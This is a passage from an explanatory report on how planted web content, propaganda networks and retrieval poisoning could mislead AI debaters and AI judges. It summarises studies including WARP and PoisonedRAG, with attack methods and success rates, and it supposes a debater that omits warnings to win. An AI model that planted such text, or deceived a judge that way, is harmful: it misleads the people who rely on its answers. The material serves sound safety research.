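2. It estimates the share of those visits that concern Ukraine from the popularity of Ukraine as a search topic on Google Trends.
3. It multiplies by the average number of questions that people ask per visit, taken from a separate study of chatbot use.
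4. It multiplies by 18%, the share of answers about the war that research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found to be influenced by Russian sources.

The first step surely gives an underestimate, because people who get news from a chatbot probably do so more than once a month. The second could be too high or too low, since people may not ask chatbots about the same things they search for on Google.

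The last step has the most problems. The 18% seems to come from *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation into chatbots that surface Russian state media. An answer can cite Russian state media to report or dispute the Russian government's claims. The American Sunlight Project also describes the figure inconsistently, first as a share of answers and later as a share of cited sources. Dividing 504,060 by 18% shows that the first three steps give about 2.8 million answers. If only 5% of them supported a false claim, as in the test by Alyukov and colleagues, the total would be about 140,000. Even that rate comes from questions written around known disinformation, unlike most people's questions about Ukraine.

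The estimate is best read as a rough guess at how many answers draw on Russian sources. It doesn't show how many Europeans receive false answers, and the phrase "at least" implies a minimum that the method can't establish.

### Grooming or data voids

Researchers also disagree about why chatbots cite these sites. One explanation is grooming, in which someone publishes large amounts of text so that AI models absorb it in training or find it when they search. NewsGuard favors this explanation for Pravda. It quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI." In a debate, text found through search would affect the debaters' citations, while text absorbed in training could also affect an AI judge's opinion before the debate starts.

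The other explanation is data voids, in which a chatbot uses unreliable pages because it finds little else. Alyukov and colleagues tested this by comparing questions about well-known and obscure claims. They reasoned that if flooding the web had worked in general, chatbots would cite Pravda on all sorts of topics. Three questions concerned well-known claims that reputable news outlets had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers to these questions cited Pravda. All 34 citations came from the other ten questions, which concerned obscure claims, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

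This is good evidence that three million articles a year haven't made Pravda a common source on well-covered topics, though the sample is small and the chatbots date from spring 2025. It's weaker evidence against manipulation than it seems, because the two explanations overlap when an attacker deliberately uses a data void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media have covered the subject.

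Lawfare, which covers law and national security, attributes some failures to stories that spread until they reached search results and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. The American election sites fit this explanation well. Their operator prepared pages for AI crawlers, and ChatGPT cited them most reliably on city council races that hardly anyone else had covered.

A false claim can also create its own void. Journalists have no reason to write that a president didn't ban a social network until somebody claims that he did, so for a while the only pages on the subject are the ones that spread the story. This may be why some failures disappear later. In NewsGuard's audit, six of ten chatbots repeated the story about the ban. In November 2025, UTS (2025), an Australian university, published an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot called the same story false and linked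 to fact-checkers. By then NewsGuard's audit had made the story famous. The result is consistent with reliable pages having filled the gap, but the test covered only two chatbots, and the models had changed in the meantime.

Fact-checkers have little reason to fill the gap about Belcarin, which only a few customers have heard of. The same may be true of subjects that are well known in one country and obscure in another. Centrum.cz reports that when a journalist at the Estonian newspaper *Postimees* asked ChatGPT about Estonians accused of working for Russia, it repeatedly cited the Russian state news agency TASS. However, AI systems can search in languages their users don't speak, so an honest debater could find corrections published in other languages. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that a chatbot found a Turkish page debunking a conspiracy theory that no other page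 had debunked.

### What two models did with data voids

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates the risk of disinformation on websites, deliberately targeted data voids in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Its researchers chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. They examined 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims.

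Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. These figures understate the difference between the models because they include answers that repeated a claim only to question it. When Claude repeated a claim, it stated it as fact 28% of the time and added a warning or a contradiction 60% of the time. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and 20%. Across all 128 answers, Claude presented a contested or false claim as true in about 20% and Mistral in about 34%.

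One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not, and only Russian state-aligned sites claimed otherwise. Mistral answered that Russia controlled the village as of August 2026, citing the Russian Ministry of Defense without any warning. But Mistral gave a different answer each of the eight times GDI asked. In one it found no evidence for the claim, in another it warned that Russia sometimes exaggerates its gains, and in a third it attributed the claim to the ministry without further comment.

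Claude also repeated the ministry's statement, but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation.

GDI chose questions for which it already knew that reliable pages were missing, so the 70% figure doesn't apply to chatbots in general. If it asked every question eight times, as it did with Volnoye, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions. The results are still relevant to debate, because a debater defending a false answer has a reason to steer the argument towards topics that reliable pages don't cover. GDI proposes excluding known propaganda sites from searches as a partial remedy, although in its small trial this didn't clearly change whether Claude's answers agreed with the claims.

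Claude was free to report its doubts about Volnoye, but a debater assigned to argue that Russia had taken the village could quote the same reports and leave out the warning. Its opponent would then have to search for confirmation, find none, and persuade the judge that the lack of confirmation is a reason to doubt the claim.

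## How planted text gets into search results and retrieved pages

A planted sentence about Belcarin can't affect a debate until a search tool returns it. Someone who wants debaters to find it can publish it on a new page and try to get search tools to return that page, or add it to a page that search tools already return.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions that planted text must meet to change an AI system's answer. The retrieval condition is that the text must be among the few that the system retrieves for a question. The generation condition is that the text must lead the language model that reads it to give the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict. A page that only repeated "Does Belcarin lower blood pressure?" would match a search for that question very well, but it would give the model no reason to answer yes.

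Debate makes the generation condition easier to meet, because a debater assigned to defend Belcarin benefits from citing such a page. The main obstacle to the page reaching the judge is therefore retrieval.

### Making a new page rank

Thousands of pages may contain the words in a query, so search engines also rank pages by signs that they are worth reading, such as links from other websites. Much search engine optimization (SEO) is harmless, such as writing clearer titles or making pages load faster, but people can also fake these signs, for instance by building a group of sites that link to one another. *Explaining poisoned SERP* (Rijo, 2026) describes search engine results pages (SERPs) where scams or malware appear prominently because somebody manipulated the ranking, hacked a site or bought a fraudulent advertisement.

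Links from other sites seem to affect citations more in some AI search tools than in others. *What Drives AI Citations?* compared pages of the same website by the number of other sites that linked to them. An increase of one standard deviation in that number went with about 34% more citations from Gemini, but only 4% more from ChatGPT. The researchers counted the links after collecting the citations, so some sites may have linked to a page because an AI tool had already made it better known.

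### Rewriting a page for AI search tools

AI search tools write answers from the pages they find, so publishers want their pages used in the answers as well as listed in the search results. *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice of editing pages for this purpose its name. The paper reported that adding quotations, statistics and references made a page more visible in the answers, while keyword stuffing, an old SEO trick of repeating likely search terms, did poorly.

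The paper's headline gain of "up to 40%" is the relative increase in how much of an answer comes from a page after it is rewritten, though marketers often cite it as a promise about ranking in ChatGPT. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question, rewrote one of them, and measured how much of the answer came from it, with later passages counting for less. An unedited page had an average share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, and adding references raised it to 24.6%.

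These results don't show that search tools would find the page more often, because the researchers had already given it to the model. Their test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, had the same limitation, since they uploaded the texts as files. When some pages gained share, others also lost it. Adding references more than doubled the share held by the page that Google ranked fifth, while the top-ranked page's share fell by 30%.

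Later experiments were less encouraging for marketers. In C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark that Martinez reviews, only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area produced a significant improvement, and none of the three involved answering questions. Gains also shrank as more competitors used the same methods. Martinez sees only weak and unstable evidence for researchers' claims that an authoritative tone raises visibility.

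Rewriting a page can even make it harder to find. The chance that an AI search tool cites a page is the product of three others:

chance of citation = chance that the tool searches the web × chance that the search returns the page × chance that the answer cites the page once the search has returned it

Edits meant to get a page cited can backfire if they make the page harder to find. Suppose a tool always searches, finds a page about Belcarin 20% of the time, and cites it in 30% of those cases. The page then has a 6% chance of being cited. Suppose adding statistics to the page raises the 30% to 40% but makes the sentences that matched the search less prominent, so the tool finds the page only 14% of the time. The chance of a citation then falls to 5.6%. These numbers are invented, but a 2026 experiment called SAGEO Arena found the same pattern in a collection of 171,003 documents. Rewriting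 the body text reduced a document's presence in the top 20 results by about 9% and its final citations by about 6%.

Martinez concludes that studies have shown rewriting a page can change how an answer uses it after retrieving it. No technique in the 45 studies had a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether search tools find a page.

### What determines which pages an AI search tool retrieves

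When nobody fixes the list of pages in advance, most of the explainable variation in citations arises before the AI system writes its answer. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations, far more than the pages' own properties did. That share is probably too low because the researchers recorded ChatGPT's searches only after collecting its answers. These searches explained 42% of the variation in citations during the last days of the collection, but 14% during the first two weeks.

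The page properties that mattered mostly concerned wording. Pages received about 14% more citations for each standard deviation increase in how closely their titles matched the questions people asked, and about 16% more for the same increase in how closely their best paragraph matched. GEO advice usually includes adding a block of frequently asked questions. Pages with such a block had 18% more citations in comparisons across websites, but no significant advantage over other pages on the same website. The difference across websites arose because the blocks are more common on popular sites. The operator of the imitation local newspapers that NPR investigated wrote many articles as questions and answers, which may have helped mainly because the text matched what voters asked.

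*What Drives AI Citations?* also tracked each step of ChatGPT's searches. ChatGPT typically rewrote a question as about four queries, retrieved 26 pages and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first and only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. At the same rank, the odds of being cited were 1.7 times as high for a company's own pages as for other pages, which would help the maker of Belcarin. These results come from questions about internet providers and business software, which ChatGPT answered with one of its smaller models.

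However, a debater looking for support can read all 26 pages and cite the last one, so a planted page may only need to appear somewhere in the list.

Appearing there regularly is harder. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question twice on one day, its queries overlapped by only 2.7% and its cited pages by 15%. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) also warns that a single answer gives an incomplete picture of which sources are visible. A planted page might determine the outcome of one debate about Belcarin but not come up when somebody reruns the debate an hour later.

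### Invented topics on the live web

A planted claim can reach AI answers quickly if nobody else has written about the subject. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a post on a personal website falsely claiming to be a world-class hot dog eater. Major chatbots and AI search services repeated the claim in less than 24 hours, according to India TV News' *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules*. Google has since made explicit that its spam policies prohibit manipulating AI search results. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* attributes the general problem to data voids, which are subjects with little published information.

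The hot-dog post was a single test of one claim, whereas *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) covered ten harmless invented topics, including fictitious products, places and foods. The researchers published one post about each topic on YouTube, on the Chinese web portal Sohu and on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, because these sites had worked best in an earlier round. They then asked ten AI search platforms three questions about each topic every day for a week.

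The posts about an invented abstract concept reached 76 of the 210 answers on that topic. Another topic failed completely, apparently because the platforms misread its name or changed it into something else. Perplexity and the Chinese services Doubao and Yuanbao cited the posts most widely, while DeepSeek never cited any of them. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four tools for the English-language web cited the concept within a week, but the other topics mostly failed. Two of the three publishing sites were Chinese, which may explain some of the difference.

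An invented topic is the easiest target for an attacker because no genuine pages compete with the planted ones. Neither test shows that planting a false claim about a well-covered subject, such as aspirin, would work.

### How far an edit can move a page up a ranking

When several pages compete, one may rank higher because its owner wrote it to suit the AI system that ranks them. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of doing this. The researchers gave a language model lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and asked it to rank the items by their descriptions. An attacker could change the description of one item in a list, and each of the 729 items served as the target in turn.

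The strongest method used a second language model to propose additions to the description, tried them on the ranker, and kept developing the ones that worked. It moved 24% of the targets to first place. A model with no access to the ranker moved 22% to first place with a single rewrite that combined several GEO styles. The two methods' average gains didn't differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Attacks that calculated a string of text from the ranker's internal weights moved at most 10% to first place, apparently because they didn't carry over to ranking instructions the attacker hadn't seen. The maker of Belcarin could therefore attempt this with little technical skill, using only a language model and a description to rewrite.

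The typical gain was modest. The researchers measured it as:

rank gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (number of items − 1)

A move from last to first scores 1. The strongest method averaged 0.179, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten. On GPT-4o-mini, the most resistant of the four language models, no method exceeded 0.099, or about 0.9 places.

Earlier papers had reported much larger gains, and Nimase and colleagues found that differences in evaluation were one reason. Texts produced by another team's method gained 0.25 on average when scored with that team's own evaluation program, but only 0.05 under the shared test conditions. The benchmark's four rankers are all small or older models. Because every list was fixed in advance, the benchmark tests what happens to a page about Belcarin after a search has found it, but not whether a search would find it.

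### What happens when everyone writes for the ranking

Honest publishers respond to rankings too. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this over 20 rounds in six subject areas, including retail, news and debate. In each round, a language model ranked the documents for each question, and a statistical model identified five features that distinguished the top 10% from the rest. A second language model then rewrote a random selection of the others, about 29% on average, to resemble the top 10%, and a third graded quality.

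In all six areas, resemblance to the winners became a poorer guide to quality. Its correlation with quality fell from 0.20 to 0.10 for general web pages and from 0.16 to 0.06 for news. When the researchers repeated the simulation in three of the areas with randomly chosen features as the target, the correlation fell much less or not at all. This suggests that the decline came from rewriting pages to rank higher rather than from rewriting in itself.

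The quality of the documents didn't clearly fall, and the correlations were already weak, so this is a small effect in a simplified setting. It matters to a judge who treats a high rank as a sign of reliability, because if every supplement company copies the features of top-ranked pages, a top rank becomes weaker evidence that a page is good, much as planted text makes a citation weaker evidence that a claim is true.

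In a check of 3,472 rewritten documents, 3.4% contained fabricated material, even though the model had instructions to preserve the facts and invent nothing. A company that only wants its page to rank higher might therefore publish a false statistic about Belcarin without intending to.

### Adding text to a page that search already returns

A comment on a popular Reddit thread benefits from the thread's existing position in search results, which a new page lacks. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested how much an attacker could gain from this. The Cornell Tech researchers call the attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

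The researchers targeted deep-research agents, which turn a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. They put 176 questions in 11 topics, such as antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel an internet contract, to three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated, and most of those came from Reddit. The same pages kept coming up, so running many searches may not protect an agent from a single bad page. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a topic that compared products.

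This seems at odds with the finding that ChatGPT's cited pages overlap by only 15% between two runs. But an attacker needs only one editable page to keep appearing, even if all the other results change. Also, the agents in this experiment used Google's results, while ChatGPT has its own ranking.

The researchers considered it unethical to plant text on the live web, so they simulated the edits. For each topic and agent, they chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words to its snippet, which was normally about 25 words long. The added words promoted something made up, in one case a Mexican restaurant near Austin, Texas. Co-STORM's report listed it among real restaurants and cited the Reddit thread whose snippet had been altered.

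The attack had to succeed twice. The added words had to reach the agent, which the researchers call exposure, and the agent then had to name the invented entity in its report. No report named it without exposure, so the overall rate is the product of the two:

overall rate = exposure rate × naming rate given exposure

For Co-STORM, this gives 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or about 31% of all reports.

| Test and measure | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
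|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet: added words reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Snippet: report named the invented entity, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Snippet: named it, all reports | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Full page: added words reached the agent | 35.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Full page: report named the invented entity, given exposure | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Full page: named it, all reports | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

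The overall rates in the snippet test, 22% to 37%, are the best summary of the attack. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports in which agents cited the planted content, but those figures are the rates at which reports named the entity, counting only runs with exposure. In those runs, the agents cited the altered page more often, in 60% to 100% of reports. In a debate, a citation alone may be enough, because the debater can supply the recommendation.

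### What made the attack work

Spreading the planted text over more pages raised exposure but didn't always lead more reports to name the invented entity. When the researchers altered results from a whole Reddit community, the added words reached STORM in 90% of runs, and 51% of all its reports named the entity. OmniThink's exposure also rose, to 86%, but only 20% of its reports named the entity, slightly fewer than when the researchers altered a single page. OmniThink gives its writing model only the passages most relevant to each part of the report, which seems to have filtered out some of the planted text.

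The attack's success also depended on the topic. When agents were exposed to the planted text, 45% to 100% of their reports named an invented roadside assistance service, depending on the agent, but at most 30% named an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were more skeptical of an unknown currency, although each topic had few runs. The attack never began for questions about weight-loss supplements, because the agents retrieved hardly any user-generated pages more than once. The researchers suspect that websites such as those of health authorities dominated the results.

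In the full-page test, the researchers altered three Reddit threads per topic by adding about 130 words at the end. The agents received the complete threads, which were typically about 1,000 words long. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet 18% to 31% of all reports named the invented entity. The genuine comments around the planted text therefore gave limited protection. None of the three agents checked whether one part of a page deserved less trust than another.

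### How realistic the simulation was

Several features of the experiment favored the attacker. The researchers picked their target pages from records of the agents' own searches, while a real attacker would have to guess from public search results. In the snippet test, they also put their text directly into the snippet, while a real search engine selects the extract and might never choose a new comment. Moderators could delete the comment first, or the search engine could take weeks to index it. All three agents also wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind current models.

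Other choices made the attack harder. The planted text always came last on the page, although a real attacker could try to move a comment higher. Moderation can also fail for a long time. Zhang and colleagues mention a Chinese Wikipedia editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that nobody exposed for over a decade.

After the researchers released an early draft, moderators of a Reddit community about supplements reported that people were already planting such text there, and the moderators changed the community's rules. This prompted the researchers to run a further test on a subject much closer to Belcarin. They collected 460 questions from communities that discuss supplements and similar substances, choosing compounds with little authoritative evidence. They put the questions to Co-STORM and added a recommendation for a nonexistent compound to the snippets of one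 page. The text reached the agent for 99 questions, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named the compound.

The 10% rate is well below the 31% for Co-STORM in the main experiment, almost entirely because the planted text reached Co-STORM less often. When the text did reach it, nearly half of its reports named the invented entity in both tests. A 10% rate could still make posting a single comment worthwhile for a supplement maker.

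The researchers couldn't attack commercial agents without altering the live web, so they examined what those agents cite. For the same 176 questions, user-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. A debater built on OpenAI's agent would therefore be less likely to cite a planted Reddit comment, but it might still read one and repeat its claim without citing it. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that ChatGPT often retrieved Reddit threads but rarely cited them.

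### Why attacks on closed collections succeed more often

In 2024, Zou and colleagues reported much higher success attacking retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using texts from a stored collection. A typical RAG system converts the question and every text into vectors, lists of numbers that roughly represent meaning. It then gives the model the texts whose vectors are most similar to the question's.

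One of the researchers' collections held 2,681,468 texts. They added five planted texts for each question they wanted to attack, and the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Five were enough because a planted text competes only with the texts most similar to the question. If the system passes five texts to the model, five planted texts that closely match the question can take all the places.

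The result depends on having several planted texts. When Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, limited the same method to one text per question, the method succeeded in only 22% to 46% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. Success was this low even though the collections were much smaller than in the original experiment, but the models and questions also differed.

Attacking the open web is harder for other reasons too. Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add texts to the collection. Anyone can put a page on the web, but a search engine may not index it, or may rank it below pages with a better reputation even if it matches the question perfectly. The attacker in the RAG experiments also knew the exact question, whereas a debater writes its own queries and changes them as its opponent raises new objections.

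Even closed collections are less vulnerable in practice than the early experiments suggested. RAG systems usually cut long documents into shorter pieces before storing them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, point out that this can separate the part of a planted passage that matches the question from the part that contains the false answer. They also found that slightly rewording the question could cut an attack's success by half. Many earlier experiments avoided both problems by using very short documents and the exact questions the attacker expected.

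Attackers can adapt, which makes these findings less reassuring. Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write planted text that survives cutting and rewording. Their method was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier ones at getting systems to give false answers. WARP takes a simpler approach, using a page that many different queries already return so that the attacker doesn't have to predict the exact query.

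### Planted text that invokes invented authorities

Lu and colleagues designed their own attack for someone who can plant only one text per question. The planted text acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that would make it obsolete, and attributes the new answer to a list of supposed authorities. For example, a page about Belcarin might say that doctors once doubted the supplement but that a review changed their minds.

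The attack succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases, across three sets of 100 questions and four language models. On one set, what the planted text said evidently mattered more than whether it ranked first. The attack put a planted text in first place for 47% of those questions and succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, while the older method from *PoisonedRAG* took first place for 90% but succeeded 30% to 46% of the time.

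Most of the collections were tiny, which made retrieval easy. Two of them contained about 200 genuine passages or fewer. Success was lowest, at 61% to 63%, on the largest collection, which had 9,139 passages. The models were also small, and each result comes from a single run.

It isn't clear how much the invented authorities contributed. Lu and colleagues varied the number of authorities from five to 25 and saw little change, and they don't claim that the authorities made the models trust the text. The story that the answer had been updated may explain most of the effect, since a model that reads an old answer and a newer one has a sensible reason to prefer the newer.

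The same story could make it harder for an honest debater to argue against Belcarin. If the debater cites a 2019 trial in which the supplement failed, the planted page already describes such trials as out of date. The debater then has to show that the later review never took place, or that the institutes said to have endorsed it don't exist.

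## How AI and human judges respond to source labels and repetition

Suppose one debater cites a health agency's page reporting that Belcarin had no effect in a trial, and the other cites two supplement blogs reporting that it lowers blood pressure. A judge who can't run a trial can consider four things: who published each page, how the page is written, how many pages each side cites, and what the judge already knows about the subject. People who plant pages can influence the first three. Belcarin's maker can call its blog an institute, have AI write it in the style of a medical journal, and publish it at ten addresses. Prior knowledge is harder to manipulate, but it doesn't help this judge, who has never heard of Belcarin.

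### How AI models rank invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much a source's name matters to 13 open-weight language models, which anyone can download. They invented 373 people, buildings, companies and other entities, then changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible facts. Because the entities were invented, no model could have learned a right answer in training. Both versions appeared as plain tables, so writing style couldn't affect the result.

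The sources were invented too. Some were government agencies or newspapers in fictional towns, and others were private individuals or social media users. The model had to choose answer A or answer B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. Models often lean towards one answer for irrelevant reasons, such as which table comes first, so the researchers subtracted that leaning:

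preference score = probability of A with sources named − probability of A without sources

Suppose two tables give different birth years for an invented architect. With no sources named, the model gives 1961 a probability of 55%, perhaps because that table comes first. The researchers then attribute 1961 to a civil registry and the other year to a social media user, and the probability rises to 63%, a score of 8 points in the registry's favor. They tested every pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

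The models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. All 13 preferred a statement with a source to one marked as having none, and all tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

This ranking is a reasonable default, but the models applied it to newspapers that don't exist. An imitation local paper such as the Kalamazoo Beacon could benefit from it too, and so could a planted page that exaggerates its readership.

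Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. The answers usually matched how the models had resolved the conflicts, but clearly contradicted it in 38 of 195 comparisons. Asking an AI judge which sources are credible is therefore an unreliable way to predict its decisions.

### What happens when one side says it twice

The researchers then compared a government agency, the highest-ranked source, with social media users, the lowest-ranked. They gave the social media version extra support in three ways and measured how far the preference score moved.

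| Support for the social media version | Sources named | Times the table appears | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media version whenever the table appeared twice, but stayed with the government version when two users shared a single table.

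This is nearly the opposite of what the evidence justifies. Two users who agree might have checked the fact separately, but one user who repeats a statement adds no evidence. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many people had posted it. Repetition also had a large effect compared with the source labels. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the government's original advantage over social media was only 3.4 points, while repetition moved the score by 33.2. Most models even preferred a repeated statement with no source to a sourced statement that appeared once.

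An instruction helped only a little. The researchers told the models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and not let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. (Fine-tuning one small model worked much better.)

These models changed their answers even when the label showed that both statements came from the same user. A judge who counted three copied websites as three separate reports would be making a more understandable mistake, because the judge might not know the pages shared a source. The result suggests that copied pages promoting Belcarin may work even if nobody tries to make them look independent. A debater might not need a second page, since it could quote the same sentence in every round, but the experiment didn't test this.

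The effect may be weaker in a real debate for several reasons. The models had to pick an answer immediately, with no step-by-step reasoning, and nobody pointed out the repetition. They came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which are far behind the best current models. The researchers also chose facts that were equally plausible, whereas a judge can often tell that one claim is less likely than another. The forced choice seems to matter less for the ranking of sources. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, and 11 of the 13 produced the same ranking as before.

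### Whether prior knowledge protects an AI judge

Knowing the answer may not protect a judge from being misled. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 995 questions, each of which it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8% after misleading context was added, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer.

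The model was easier to mislead about a fact when it knew less about the surrounding subject. The researchers tested this knowledge with related questions, then compared the facts whose surroundings the model knew best with those it knew worst. When every other agent gave the same wrong answer, accuracy fell from 98% to 81% for the best-known group and from 97% to 62% for the least-known. A single agent giving the right answer markedly improved accuracy in both groups, which is encouraging for debate, where the judge always hears from an opponent. Misleading text did more damage when it seemed to come from an academic paper or a well-known news outlet than when it came from a friend.

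These tests also show that step-by-step reasoning isn't a dependable remedy. For the less well-connected facts, reasoning before answering increased the loss of accuracy in a Qwen2.5 model from 26% to 32%. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn worked better, reducing the loss in the Qwen3 model from 29% to 16%.

A model trained on thousands of pages about aspirin might therefore resist a planted claim about it fairly well. It would have no such protection against a planted claim about Belcarin, because it has learned neither the answer nor anything closely related to it.

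### Invented references in front of newer AI judges

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, ran a test much closer to judging a debate. Three more recent models each saw a right and a wrong answer to 500 questions from TruthfulQA, the set on common misconceptions that Menick and colleagues had used with GopherCite. Only the wrong answers came with invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon. The researchers then tried two remedies: warning the judge beforehand about being swayed by signs of authority, or having it review its verdict afterwards.

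| Judge | Correct verdicts, no warning | With a warning | After reviewing its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Without a warning, Gemma did barely better than chance. It's hard to say how many of the errors the invented references caused, because the researchers also weakened the right answers and didn't report how the judges did on the originals. But in another test built from TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers sounded certain and the right ones hesitant, the same three judges chose correctly 92% to 99% of the time. Invented references therefore seem to mislead judges considerably more than a confident tone does. Professional formatting also had little effect in a separate test on mathematics problems, where the judges were right at least 91% of the time.

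Reviewing the verdict worked less well than a warning because Claude typically recognized that the reference was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased. Its reason was that the answer was relevant to the question.

The warning's success in this test may not carry over to real debates. Only the wrong answers had references, so a judge could have scored 100% by rejecting every answer with a reference. In a real debate, the honest side also cites sources, and a warned judge might distrust those too.

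Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that references can make models more likely to misjudge true claims. They gave seven models true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, with a real reference, an invented one or none. Another model marked the responses. Adding an invented reference to a true claim raised the error rate of all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT 5.4 mini's error rate rose from 18% to 37%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 32% to 47%. Adding a real reference to a true claim also raised the error rate of six of the seven.

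Invented references made three models, including Haiku and GPT 5.4 mini, less likely to misjudge false claims, and three others, including two Gemma models, more likely to. The first three responded as though the references had made them suspicious. Some of that suspicion was probably justified, because half the references came from a different field than the claim, as when a claim about heart disease cites a law journal.

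The prestige of the journal made no consistent difference, and an invented article in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. Schuster and colleagues did find a clear ranking of sources, but their models had to choose between two sources that contradicted each other, and a government agency differs from an anonymous user much more than one journal differs from another.

### Expert labels and unexplained verdicts

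In a debate, the judge may form an opinion after the first speeches and then hear that an expert disagrees. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, studied this with questions from medicine, science and law, each paired with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another AI assistant disagreed, and varied only whether they described that assistant as a specialist. GPT-4o-mini gave up 10.0% of its correct answers when the assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when it was described as a specialist, although the assistant gave no reasons in either case.

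Changing one's mind isn't bad in itself, because the first answer may be wrong. It improves accuracy only if:

share of wrong answers changed ÷ share of right answers changed > number of right answers ÷ number of wrong answers

Suppose a judge is right about 90 debates out of 100, then changes 20% of its wrong verdicts and 10% of its right ones. It corrects two mistakes and makes nine new ones, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 83% even though it was twice as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one. Of the models Tang and Lin tested, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid losing accuracy when a specialist disagreed. A judge who starts at even odds on Belcarin can be much less selective, since it only has to change wrong verdicts more often than right ones to become more accurate.

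The label mattered less in newer models. In the test that best isolated the label's effect, the anonymous assistant and the specialist gave identical arguments. Three models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, sided with the specialist 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often. For four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the difference averaged 2.0 points and wasn't statistically significant for any single model. These models were given the relevant excerpt, but the judge of a debate about Belcarin may have only the debaters' quotations.

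When labels do influence a verdict, the judge's explanation may not reveal it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI judges preferred answers labeled as an expert's to those labeled as an ordinary person's, and both to those labeled as coming from an AI or an unknown source. They almost never mentioned the label in their written reasons. The judges also favored answers labeled as recent, which may help explain why planted text works so well when it describes the accepted answer as out of date.

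### Whether citations make people trust an answer more

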